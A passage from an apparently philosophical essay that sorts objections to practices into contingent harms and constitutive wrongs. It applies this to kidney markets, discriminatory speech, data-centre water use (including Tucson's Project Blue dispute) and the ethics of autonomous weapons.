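That is a good answer to the objection from coercion. For example, a public health service could be the only buyer and could turn away anyone in debt. But a kidney market involves payment however it is set up, and Sandel's objection from corruption is to the payment itself, so it needs a different answer.

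Brennan and Jaworski answer that the meaning of a payment depends on culture. If people find kidney sales degrading only because of what money symbolises in their society, they could come to see money differently and go on selling kidneys. The degradation would then be contingent, even though engineering could not remove it. Dan Layman, whose abstract appears in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Some Commentary on the Semiotics of Markets* (2016), accepts that market symbolism varies between cultures, but replies that some sales embody the wrong attitude to what is being sold, which is different from symbolising it. Someone who charges a friend by the hour for sitting with him after a funeral arguably treats friendship as a service, even in a country where nobody would find the charge rude.

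Brennan and Jaworski's own test is to imagine the same activity without the money, much as one can imagine the mulching programme run by clerks instead of an algorithm. The test helps find where a wrong comes from. If giving away a kidney is fine, any wrong in selling one must come from the sale or the conditions around it. But the test can't show that there is no such wrong, and they and Sandel disagree about whether there is one.

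Silver raises a more practical difficulty. A guitarist who picks a bad setting can turn the knob back without anyone getting hurt, but a government that legalises kidney sales may encourage gangs to take organs by force, and it can't easily undo a market once one exists. Silver argues that we are not permitted to create a market if the acceptable version of it isn't feasible. Brennan and Jaworski (2020) state their own thesis in terms of "some realistic and plausible way" of structuring a market, and so concede that an acceptable version must be more than imaginable, which is also true for machines.

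### Speech

When you say "I promise to cut the lawn on Saturday", you are making a promise, not just describing one. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "illocutionary acts" for acts like this, which we perform in saying something. He distinguished these acts from the effects our words have on people who understand them, such as persuasion or fear.

McGowan (2009), in *On Pragmatics, Exercitive Speech Acts and Pornography*, distinguishes speech that causes discrimination from speech that constitutes it. Someone who persuades others that non-white people are inferior may cause them to discriminate. An employer who tells his hiring committee "From now on, we no longer hire non-whites" sets a discriminatory policy by saying so, because he has the authority to set company policy. American law treats his utterance itself as an illegal act of discrimination, but typically protects racist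 persuasion as free speech.

The distinction became prominent because the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon claimed that pornography subordinates women, as well as causing other people to subordinate them. Many philosophers found this preposterous because they thought pictures and words could only depict subordination or cause it. In *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993), Rae Langton defended the claim with the example of a lawmaker in apartheid South Africa who enacts a law by saying "Blacks are no longer permitted to vote." In saying this, he ranks black people as inferior, legitimates discrimination against them and deprives them of an important power. Speech can therefore subordinate, and Langton argued that pornography does so in a similar way.

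McGowan replies that pornography is not much like the lawmaker's announcement. The lawmaker, like the employer, states the rule he is making, while pornography doesn't seem to state any rule about what people may do to women. Someone who makes a rule this way normally also intends to, and has authority over the people it governs. Langton therefore shows that MacKinnon's claim makes sense, but hasn't yet shown that it is true.

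MacKinnon's definition causes a separate problem, because it makes pornography subordinate women by definition. She defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words", so a film that doesn't subordinate women isn't pornography in her sense, however explicit it is. The open question is how much of what people ordinarily call pornography her definition covers. One could do the same with any technology. If we define "thirsty computing" as running computers in a way that drains rivers, no cooling system could make thirsty computing harmless, but we would have learned nothing about data centres.

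McGowan thinks speech can also change what is permissible without an announcement from anyone in charge. In *Beyond Speech Acts* (2022), she describes a young man who steps towards an Asian woman in the street and angrily tells her that he lost his job because of "your virus" and that she should go back where she belongs. He has no authority over her and may not mean to lay down any rule, but McGowan argues that remarks like his still enact norms, often without anyone quite noticing.

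The usual American remedy for hate speech is more speech that contests it. McGowan objects that this puts the burden on the woman, who may not be safe if she argues, and that studies find people rarely do argue. She also thinks it misses part of what is wrong, because it treats the man as if he had only expressed an opinion. Correcting what somebody said does not always undo what they did by saying it. The employer's committee might convince him that he is mistaken about non-white workers, but the policy would stand until he withdrew it.

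It is less obvious that the man in the street has changed any norm, since passers-by can ignore him or tell him off. *Regulating Speech* (2024) argues instead that McGowan is mistaken to focus on harm. Showing that ordinary speech is harmful is harder than she thinks, and it does less than she thinks to establish that the speech is wrong. Suppose the hiring committee ignores the employer and goes on choosing the best applicants. No applicant is denied a job because of what he said, but he still seems to have wronged the people he tried to shut out. If so, his words constitute a wrong whatever the committee does, and whether they also cause harm depends on its response.

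### Wrong in itself and wrong because forbidden

Lawyers have an older distinction that is easy to confuse with all of these. A *malum in se* is wrong in itself, as murder is, while a *malum prohibitum* is wrong only because the law forbids it, as driving on the left is in France. We tell them apart by asking whether the act would still be wrong without the law, whereas in the repair test we keep the law as it is and imagine a better machine.

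Whether an act would be wrong without a law against it is a separate question from whether a technical fix would remove the wrong. A factory owner who lets a worn valve leak poison into a village well wrongs the villagers whether or not a law forbids it, but the wrong is contingent because he could replace the valve. Driving on the left in France is wrong only because French law forbids it, but the wrong is constitutive because it lies in driving on the left itself, so no improvement to the car would remove it.

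When the philosopher Robert Sparrow claims that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, he means that it would be wrong to use them even if no treaty banned them. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the weapons themselves might still want a treaty, perhaps to prevent an arms race. Once her country had signed, she could object to its using the weapons because that would break the treaty. Her objection would hold even if the weapons became more accurate, but only while the treaty was in force.

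## Water use by data centres

Water use seems to be the clearest example of an objection that better technology could resolve, and Pope Leo treats it as such in his encyclical. Whether technology could resolve it depends on where the water goes and the trade-offs of using less.

### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the operator has to get out of the building. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes how a typical large data centre removes this heat. Air or liquid carries it away from the computers, a loop of chilled water carries it to a refrigeration unit, and another loop carries it outdoors. In many data centres that last loop ends in a cooling tower, which sprays warm water downwards while air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest goes round again. Minerals build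 up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some of it and top up the tower.

Data centres also use water indirectly, through their electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations need cooling too, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water through evaporation. Wind turbines and solar panels need very little water. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) reports estimates that data centres' indirect water consumption is 2.4 to 12 times their on-site consumption.

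Withdrawal is all the water that a facility takes from a source, while consumption is the part it doesn't return. A household consumes little of what it withdraws because most of the water goes back through the sewers, whereas a cooling tower evaporates most of its water. Cooley and Shimabuku found both figures for 36 data centres, and the median one consumed 74% of what it withdrew, compared with about 12% for American public water supplies as a whole. A farmer downstream therefore usually loses more water to a data centre than to a housing estate that withdraws the same amount.

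### How much water

Li, Yang and colleagues drew attention to the subject with their early estimates in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023). They calculated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could evaporate 700,000 litres of fresh water on site. They also projected that AI would account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water withdrawals worldwide in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. Another early estimate, which *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) still repeats, was half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses.

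In August 2025, Google published a much lower figure for its Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. The older estimate works out at 10 to 50 millilitres per response, but for an older model. Google's figure also leaves out the water used to generate electricity, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out.

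Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, is a standard source for national figures in the United States. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates that in 2023 the country's data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site, up from 21 billion in 2014, and nearly 800 billion litres indirectly, through the generation of their electricity. These totals cover all data centre work, including email and video as well as AI.

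A Harvard study estimates that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for electricity (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026). A United Nations University report estimates that generating electricity for data centres worldwide consumed about 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 (AP, *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres*, 2026).

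Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, or about 41 billion litres, 34% more than the year before (Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026)). Amazon reported using 9.5 billion litres, with a 2% fall at the data centres it owns directly. Although the two companies are in much the same business, Google used 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, almost ten times Amazon's 0.12, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*.

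Google points out that American data centres use less than 1% of the water that Americans put on their lawns. But people experience shortages locally, and in 2021 Google's data centres took 29% of all the water used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon (*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026)). In *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) compared the water demand of ten American sites with the capacity of the water systems that serve them, and found that it ranged from 0.2% to 134% of capacity.

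Annual totals also hide how much water data centres use on peak days. Cooling towers evaporate the most water in hot weather, when other demand for water is also high. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data centre's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A town has to build pipes and treatment works large enough for that peak. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when one developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

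### Why the estimates differ

Masanet reviewed 31 studies and showed that an analyst could reach American totals for 2030 that differ 24-fold, using only assumptions that appear in published work. The basic calculation is:

total water = *E* × (*D* + *P* × *G*)

Here *E* is the electricity the computers use, and *D* is the water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of that electricity. *P* is the electricity the whole building uses per kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, and *G* is the water consumed in generating each kilowatt-hour. Small disagreements about these quantities multiply into a large disagreement about total water use.

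| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, billion kWh | 295 | 612 |
| *D*, litres per kWh | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| *P* | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| *G*, litres per kWh | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| **Total, trillion litres** | **0.4** | **9.7** |

Much of the disagreement about *G* comes from hydroelectric dams. An analyst can attribute all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity, or can subtract what the land would have lost anyway and divide the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and the reservoir's other uses. In one American data set, the first method gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour and the second gives 4.32. Some studies also report withdrawals while others report consumption, and a number report "use" without specifying which they mean.

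*Empire of AI* (2025), a book by the journalist Karen Hao, overstated the water use of a data centre that Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, relative to that of local residents by a factor of about a thousand. In a correction, Hao (2025) explains that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. The corrected text says that the data centre could use more water than all of the roughly 88,000 residents combined.

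The corrected arithmetic is right. Google's 169 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the residents' 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The residents' total is about 159 litres per person per day, which is plausible, whereas the mistaken units would give less than a glass.

But 169 litres a second is the most Google would have been allowed to draw. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Andy Masley, the blogger whose questions led to the correction, puts the real figure at about 0.22 times the city's use. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how far to discount a permitted maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her "could use" is defensible, though a reader may easily take it for "would use". She also changed a sentence saying that AI could "consume" over a trillion gallons a year by 2027,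 because Li and colleagues had projected withdrawals.

### From one prompt to a city's supply

At Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per text prompt, a hypothetical billion chatbot prompts a day would consume 260,000 litres a day, or about 95 million litres a year.

Suppose all the cooling happens in Tucson, a desert city in Arizona. Besides drinking water, Tucson has a supply of reclaimed water, made up of treated sewage and cleaned-up groundwater. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page puts this supply at about 32,000 acre-feet (about 39 billion litres) a year. The billion daily prompts would take about 0.24% of it.

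Generating the electricity also uses water. Google puts the median prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, and LBNL's average for American data centres is 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, which adds about 1.1 millilitres per prompt. This raises the yearly total to about 490 million litres, though most of that would evaporate at power stations, which might be far from Tucson.

Multiplying a median by the number of prompts can underestimate the total, because a few very long prompts may use far more water than the typical one. Data centres also do other work besides answering text prompts, and Google's actual consumption in 2025 was more than 400 times the 95 million litres in this example. Project Blue, a single development proposed for Tucson, would have needed about 1,910 acre-feet a year, which is 6% of the reclaimed water supply and about 25 times as much as the billion daily prompts. A person can reasonably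 ignore the water used by one chatbot prompt, but a city deciding whether to connect a data centre needs to know how much the whole site will use, especially in July.

### What it costs to use less

The most direct remedy is dry cooling, which blows outside air over sealed pipes, much as a car radiator does. The pipes need filling once and flushing occasionally. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a large data centre takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

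The main drawback of dry cooling is that it uses more electricity. At one company's planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% compared with dry cooling at the summer peak, according to a source that Han and colleagues quote. Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling may also take water. If an operator saves 1.15 litres on site for every kilowatt-hour of computing, and generating its electricity takes 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average that LBNL gives, an extra quarter of a kilowatt-hour for cooling would cancel the saving. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) gives a lower figure of 0.49 to 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour for gas plants with cooling towers, so an operator supplied by such plants could use more extra electricity before losing the saving. Wind and solar generation use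 hardly any water, so almost all of the saving would remain.

Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling. Masanet warns that these systems can still lose water, though residents may assume they do not. The liquid that runs past the computers may circulate in a sealed loop while a tower outside sprays water over the pipes to cool them. It is more useful to ask a developer how the heat leaves the building than whether the cooling is closed-loop.

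The trade-off between water and electricity use may be easing because new AI computers can use much warmer coolant. Masanet calculates that if the coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, outside air of up to 40°C can cool it without a refrigeration unit, and most places are cooler than that most of the time. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, is also optimistic about cooling, but calls the water that power stations use "the real elephant in the pool".

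Operators can also use reclaimed water instead of drinking water. In the facilities that Cooley and Shimabuku examined, 76% of the water withdrawn was fit to drink. Reclaimed water requires separate pipes, which would have cost more than $100 million in Tucson, and it may already have a use. Tucson puts much of its surplus reclaimed water back into the ground or into the Santa Cruz River, where it supports wildlife.

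Building data centres in wetter places would help too, but developers also look for cheap land, available electricity, fast networks and tax breaks. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two-thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. They conclude that water has not been a major factor in choosing sites.

A high enough price might change that. Tucson proposed to charge Project Blue an extra $750 per acre-foot to pay for replacing the water it used. At 1,910 acre-feet a year, the charge would have come to about $1.4 million annually, while the first phase of the development would cost $3.6 billion. The charge might have paid for a good deal of conservation, but it probably would not have changed anyone's choice of cooling system.

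Disclosing water use costs operators comparatively little. It saves no water directly, but a town that doesn't know a data centre's peak demand can't price the water or plan its supply. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites research finding that fewer than a third of operators measure how much water they use per unit of computing.

### Applying the repair test

The practice here is running many computers in one place to provide computing to people elsewhere. An operator can stop taking water that farmers need, as in the earlier example of the dry basin, and still continue the practice. Water use is therefore not constitutive of the practice, unless using up resources is part of what AI is, as some critics hold.

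People also seem able to make this repair. Amazon says it relies on air cooling 90% of the time. In June 2026 Google broke ground on an air-cooled data centre in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried years earlier about a nearby lake (PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*). On-site water use is therefore a contingent harm. The harm from water used to generate electricity is contingent too, but reducing it may mean changing a region's power stations, which takes longer and is only partly up to the data centre's operator.

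The test compares a data centre with a better version of itself, and leaves out how many data centres people will build. Google reported that emissions per median Gemini prompt fell 44-fold in a year, yet the company's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 and its water consumption by 34%. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect American data centres to use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Han and colleagues project that operators will need 227 to 604 million gallons a day of new peak water capacity by 2030, even if they cut their water use per unit of computing by 10% every year. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. Growth can outpace efficiency for years even while every building improves, though Amazon's small reduction suggests that it does not always do so.

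Repair can also come too late. An aquifer may take centuries to refill, and pumping too much water from it can compact the ground so that the aquifer never holds as much again. Han and colleagues report that finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more. Google says its conservation projects replenished 78% of the fresh water it consumed in 2025, but water saved in one river basin does not refill the wells in another.

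### Project Blue

The dispute over Project Blue was nearly a public application of the repair test. In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell 290 acres outside Tucson to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for a data centre campus. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the site could use city water. On its web page, the city made a strong case on water. The site would use drinking water for less than two years and then reclaimed water for cooling, and Beale would replace every gallon. The city also acknowledged a "communication void" that arose because officials had signed non-disclosure agreements early in the negotiations.

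On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the project. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson city council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) describes weeks of public anger over the lack of transparency, as well as worries about water and electricity bills. Beale then told the county that it would build anyway and cool the site with air in a closed loop.

 The Arizona Daily Star described this as sidestepping the council's decision, since the site would no longer need city water for cooling.

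Opposition continued after the project switched to air cooling. Water had been a major concern, but critics now talked about energy demand and air and water contamination, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Amazon, which had long planned to run the site, reportedly withdrew after the switch, so a feasible fix may still not suit a particular company.

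The complaint about secrecy didn't depend on the cooling system either. Even if the data centre had never needed any water, a resident who learned that officials had agreed to keep months of negotiations secret could still say that they owed her an account of what they were doing in her name. The city's defence is that companies don't want competitors to learn their plans, and that a city that refuses to sign secrecy agreements will lose investment. It also planned public hearings before any final vote. This defence has some force, since residents did get to object and the council sided with them. But the county had agreed to the rezoning and the sale before much of this information came out.

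Secrecy of this kind is a contingent wrong, because a company can build and run a data centre without it. Engineers can't remove it, though, so the remedy has to be political. In August 2026 Tucson adopted rules that require a public review, including a hearing, of any proposed large data centre (City of Tucson, *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers*, 2026). The secrecy continues elsewhere. In *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Hawkins (2026) reports on a similar case in Louisiana and describes non-disclosure agreements as a tactic used around the country.

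It is harder to determine how much influence residents are owed. If every neighbour had to consent, hardly anyone could build anything. A more modest duty would be to tell residents what is planned while they can still change the decision. Officials can breach that duty even if the project does no damage.

In April 2026 Tucson took back a water meter from the Project Blue site after finding that a contractor had used two acre-feet of city water for construction (Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*). The amount was tiny for a city with 32,000 acre-feet of reclaimed water alone. The city manager objected that the council had refused to supply the project at all, though he also asked Beale to replace the water. Beale answered that the city had issued a permit and the contractor had followed the normal procedure. If the permit was valid, the contractor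 may have wronged nobody. If it wasn't, the case resembles the stranger's nap in your bed, and replacing the water would make up the loss, but the city still would not have agreed to the use.

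## Autonomous weapons

People object to autonomous weapons for reasons that range from unreliable sensors to the dignity of the person the weapon kills. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) distinguishes between ethical objections that do not depend on the limits of technology and those that do, namely that a machine could not comply with the law or ethical norms. The ICRC suggested that the first kind might be more useful in policy debates, since it is hard to predict how far machines will improve.

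This resembles the distinction between contingent harms and constitutive wrongs, but an objection can be independent of technology without identifying a constitutive wrong. One of the ICRC's examples is the worry that distance from the battlefield makes violence easier to use. More accurate weapons would not address this worry, but the effect is contingent, like the lower threshold for war that Pope Leo warns about. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that the worry applies equally to human-piloted drones, so it is not specific to autonomous weapons.

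Autonomous weapons in the broad sense already exist. Warships use them to shoot down incoming missiles, which raises no concern about dignity because the target is an object. The ICRC finds the ethical concerns most acute when a weapon targets people directly, so the practice to test is letting a machine select and attack human beings without a person choosing each target. The boundary is a little blurred, since a weapon that attacks only tanks also kills the people inside them.

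### Telling soldiers from civilians

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and not to cause civilian deaths out of proportion to the military advantage. Sparrow describes how hard this is for a machine. It would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and even then, in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour without taking part in the fighting. A tank may be an old one that children climb on in a playground. A soldier lying still may be waiting in ambush, or unconscious and badly wounded, in which case attacking him is unlawful. Judging proportionality also requires knowing how much the target matters, whether there is another way to attack it, and what will happen if the attack is delayed.

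In 2016, Sparrow doubted that a computer could do all this without something like human intelligence. AI systems have since become far better at recognising objects and reasoning about unfamiliar situations, but the repair test doesn't depend on how good they are now. If a machine always got these judgments right, someone who objected that it might mistake her umbrella for a rifle would have no complaint left. The harm she fears is contingent if people can build such a machine under present conditions, and inseparable in practice if they can't.

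The answer may also depend on where the weapons are used. Few civilians are present in a submarine battle, and aircraft and tanks look different from cars on radar. Sparrow concludes that in settings like these, autonomous weapons might identify military targets more reliably than people do, so they are not "inherently indiscriminate". He is less sure that they could recognise a surrender, although ships and vehicles might carry a beacon to signal one. In a crowded city, it could be impossible in practice to use the weapons without misidentifying targets.

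Hacking is also a contingent harm. It may be impossible to write software that an enemy could never take over, but a takeover is not part of the practice of using autonomous weapons. Autonomy even removes one weakness of remotely piloted drones, which need a radio or satellite link that an enemy can jam.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave better than soldiers. In Sparrow's summary, a robot could take more risk to confirm its target, would have better sensors, and would not act out of fear or anger. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to keep the weapon within the rules, while a human operator monitored the weapon's reasoning and could step in.

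Sparrow replies that a weapon that has to consult a human loses much of its speed and can't work without a radio link. To know when to consult one, it would also have to recognise a difficult moral question, which he thinks takes as much judgment as answering it. This last claim seems too strong, since people often know when a question is too hard for them.

Arkin can also reply that the machine only has to do better than people. He cites the attitudes and conduct of American soldiers in Iraq as evidence that this is not a very high standard. Sparrow thinks it is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that the comparison justifies using the weapon only for someone who cares about nothing except the number of civilian deaths.

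The case for autonomous weapons might be stronger if civilians preferred them. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow accepts that such a preference can be rational, but says it hardly amounts to consent, because an army is offering people a choice between two ways of putting their lives at risk. So the dispute, which began with sensors, becomes one that better engineering can't settle, about how well a weapon must work before anyone may use it.

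### Who answers for a death

In 2007 Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon did. As Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set it out, the argument has four main premises:

1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy combatants we kill.
2. We could not justly hold the programmer or the commanding officer responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
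3. We could not justly hold the weapon itself responsible.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.

Sparrow argues that it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers designed it to learn from experience, so they could neither control nor predict what it would do. The commander is in the position of an officer whose subordinate disobeys orders. And nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

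Purves and Jenkins have replied in other work that a flawless machine would make no errors for anyone to answer for. If it never bombs surrendering soldiers, it is hard to see why it matters that nobody would be responsible if it did. On this view, the objection does not survive the repair test. But the first premise covers every enemy combatant, not only those who die by mistake. A soldier's widow might think she is entitled to know who decided to kill her husband, even though the killing was lawful, and she would still have no answer if the machine made no mistakes.

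Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny the second premise. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for reasons but not well enough to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller reply that child soldiers leave no gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for what the children did. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. They conclude that commanders and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous weapon would also be responsible for its unjust killings.

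Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. If the bridge is rated for 5 tons and collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if everyone did their job and the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, since making it strong enough would have been a waste of money. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Public authorities would set one for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only in the conditions it allowed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody failed and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, though somebody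 might owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

Whether this is acceptable depends on whether it is fair to expose civilians to the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that about 40 will die if nobody intervenes. Three of the possible policies are:

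| Policy | Risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before in order to protect the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G. An army that used them would take its own soldiers out of danger and put civilians on the other side at less risk than human troops would. The weapons would be permissible only if they did reduce the risk to civilians and kept it as low as the technology allowed.

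This is a better answer to Sparrow's demand for perfection than Arkin's, because it considers what each civilian could reasonably accept as well as the total number of deaths. But the comparison assumes the war would happen with or without autonomous weapons. If the weapons halved the risk to civilians in each war, but governments went to war three times as often, civilians would face one and a half times as much risk overall. It is also uncertain whether the weapons would reduce the risk within a single war. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question, and the ICRC described claims of reduced risk as contentious, given the lack of supporting evidence.

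### Dignity and respect

Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint about being attacked. Critics who appeal to dignity think combatants may have a complaint about how they are attacked. Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told diplomats in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" when machines decide whether to use force against them.

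The argument starts from the claim that how someone dies in war matters, as well as whether they die. Respect for a person's dignity requires that another human being consider whether killing them is necessary. A machine can't consider this, so it denies its victims their dignity even when they are lawful targets. Peter Asaro had similarly argued in 2012 that a decision to take a life requires human judgment, which people may not hand over to an automated process. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later advised campaigners to emphasize dignity over the danger to civilians, because better technology could undermine arguments based on that danger.

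Sparrow tries to explain the indignity by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we have to treat an enemy as a person. On his view, what we do to an enemy must express an attitude towards him that he could recognise. A soldier who asks whether somebody is a combatant or a civilian acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine makes the decision, nobody relates to the target in this way.

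Sparrow then raises a serious difficulty. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. The ICRC also notes that autonomous weapons resemble mines, which the US Department of Defense has described as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If the officer can respect the people his missile kills, it seems that he could also respect those he kills with an autonomous weapon. It would be odd to reply that the robot does the killing and not the officer, since the robot isn't a moral agent.

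A critic could also object to missiles and mines. Many people are uneasy about mines, and a 1997 treaty bans those designed to kill people. But someone who rejects every weapon that kills strangers at a distance objects to most of modern warfare.

Sparrow himself relies on convention. Societies differ on what counts as mutilating a corpse, but it is still a grave wrong to treat an enemy's corpse in a way that one's own society regards as mutilation, even though the dead man feels nothing. Survey respondents express strong hostility to robots that kill people, and Sparrow takes this to mean that most of us think sending a robot to kill someone treats them like vermin. If the act does express that attitude, it wrongs the target.

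Skerker and colleagues reply that the weapons people usually regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. The comparison with corpses partly answers this, because it shows that disrespect doesn't require suffering. Skerker and colleagues also say that we need to assess what the public feels before treating it as decisive evidence, which seems right.

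Under the repair test, the appeal to convention implies that no improvement to the weapon would remove the insult, but a change in what people think of robots might. Brennan and Jaworski similarly say that people could stop finding payment for kidneys degrading. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics would like, but he still considers it strong enough to justify a treaty.

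### The reasons for which soldiers kill

A soldier can kill a legitimate target for a bad reason, such as hatred of the target's race, and writers on just war have long thought such motives matter morally. In 2015 Purves and Jenkins, together with Bradley Strawser, used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. If machines have none of these, they cannot kill for the right reasons, however well they choose their targets. The three philosophers compared deploying such weapons to deploying sociopaths who can't be moved by moral reasons.

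They regarded this as a pro tanto objection, one that would apply to any weapon of this kind but could be outweighed, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives would have reason to welcome the machines.

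The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller similarly argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Psychological research on bias, fear and exhaustion suggests that few people in combat are like this, and Heller expects that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than humans do. In a 2025 exchange with him, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic objected to his confidence in the technology. They had argued earlier that a lack of passion is no safeguard, because some of the worst killing in history was systematic, and that systematic killing encourages people to value their victims less.

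Heller's argument works well against predictions that machines will behave worse than soldiers. It is less effective against the claim that soldiers owe it to their enemies to decide for themselves whether to kill, because people can have a duty even if they often perform it badly. But a frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at a movement in a doorway has hardly considered the dignity of the person there, and critics of autonomous weapons still have to explain what that person gains from being shot at by a human rather than a machine.

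### What soldiers have agreed to

Skerker and colleagues offer an explanation based on what soldiers have agreed to. People ordinarily have a right not to be attacked. On the traditional view, opposing soldiers give up this right with respect to each other, so a soldier who kills an enemy in battle is not a murderer, even if his country should not have gone to war.

On this account, soldiers give up the right only to agents who can weigh moral reasons, including reasons not to shoot, and who understand the value of human life. A machine is said to be unable to understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A soldier also cannot transfer his permission to kill to a machine, since the permission comes with duties that the machine cannot bear. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy soldiers therefore breaks the agreement and wrongs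 them. The nineteen-year-old differs from the machine, on this account, because he could have recognised a reason to hold his fire, even if he didn't.

Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that their account is controversial. Many philosophers now deny that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have the same right to kill as those who resist them. Skerker and colleagues also assume that soldiers are volunteers and leave conscripts for another argument. Their main aim is to explain why so many people find autonomous weapons grotesque, and they say their account could do this even if the traditional view of soldiers were mistaken. In that case, though, it would give us no reason to share the feeling.

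The terms of an unwritten agreement are also hard to establish. If soldiers everywhere expected to face machines and enlisted anyway, they might be giving up their right not to be attacked by machines too. Skerker and colleagues could answer that nobody can give permission to something that can't hold it. But a cruise missile can't hold permission either, so the answer works only if an autonomous weapon is more than a tool.

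### Machines as moral agents

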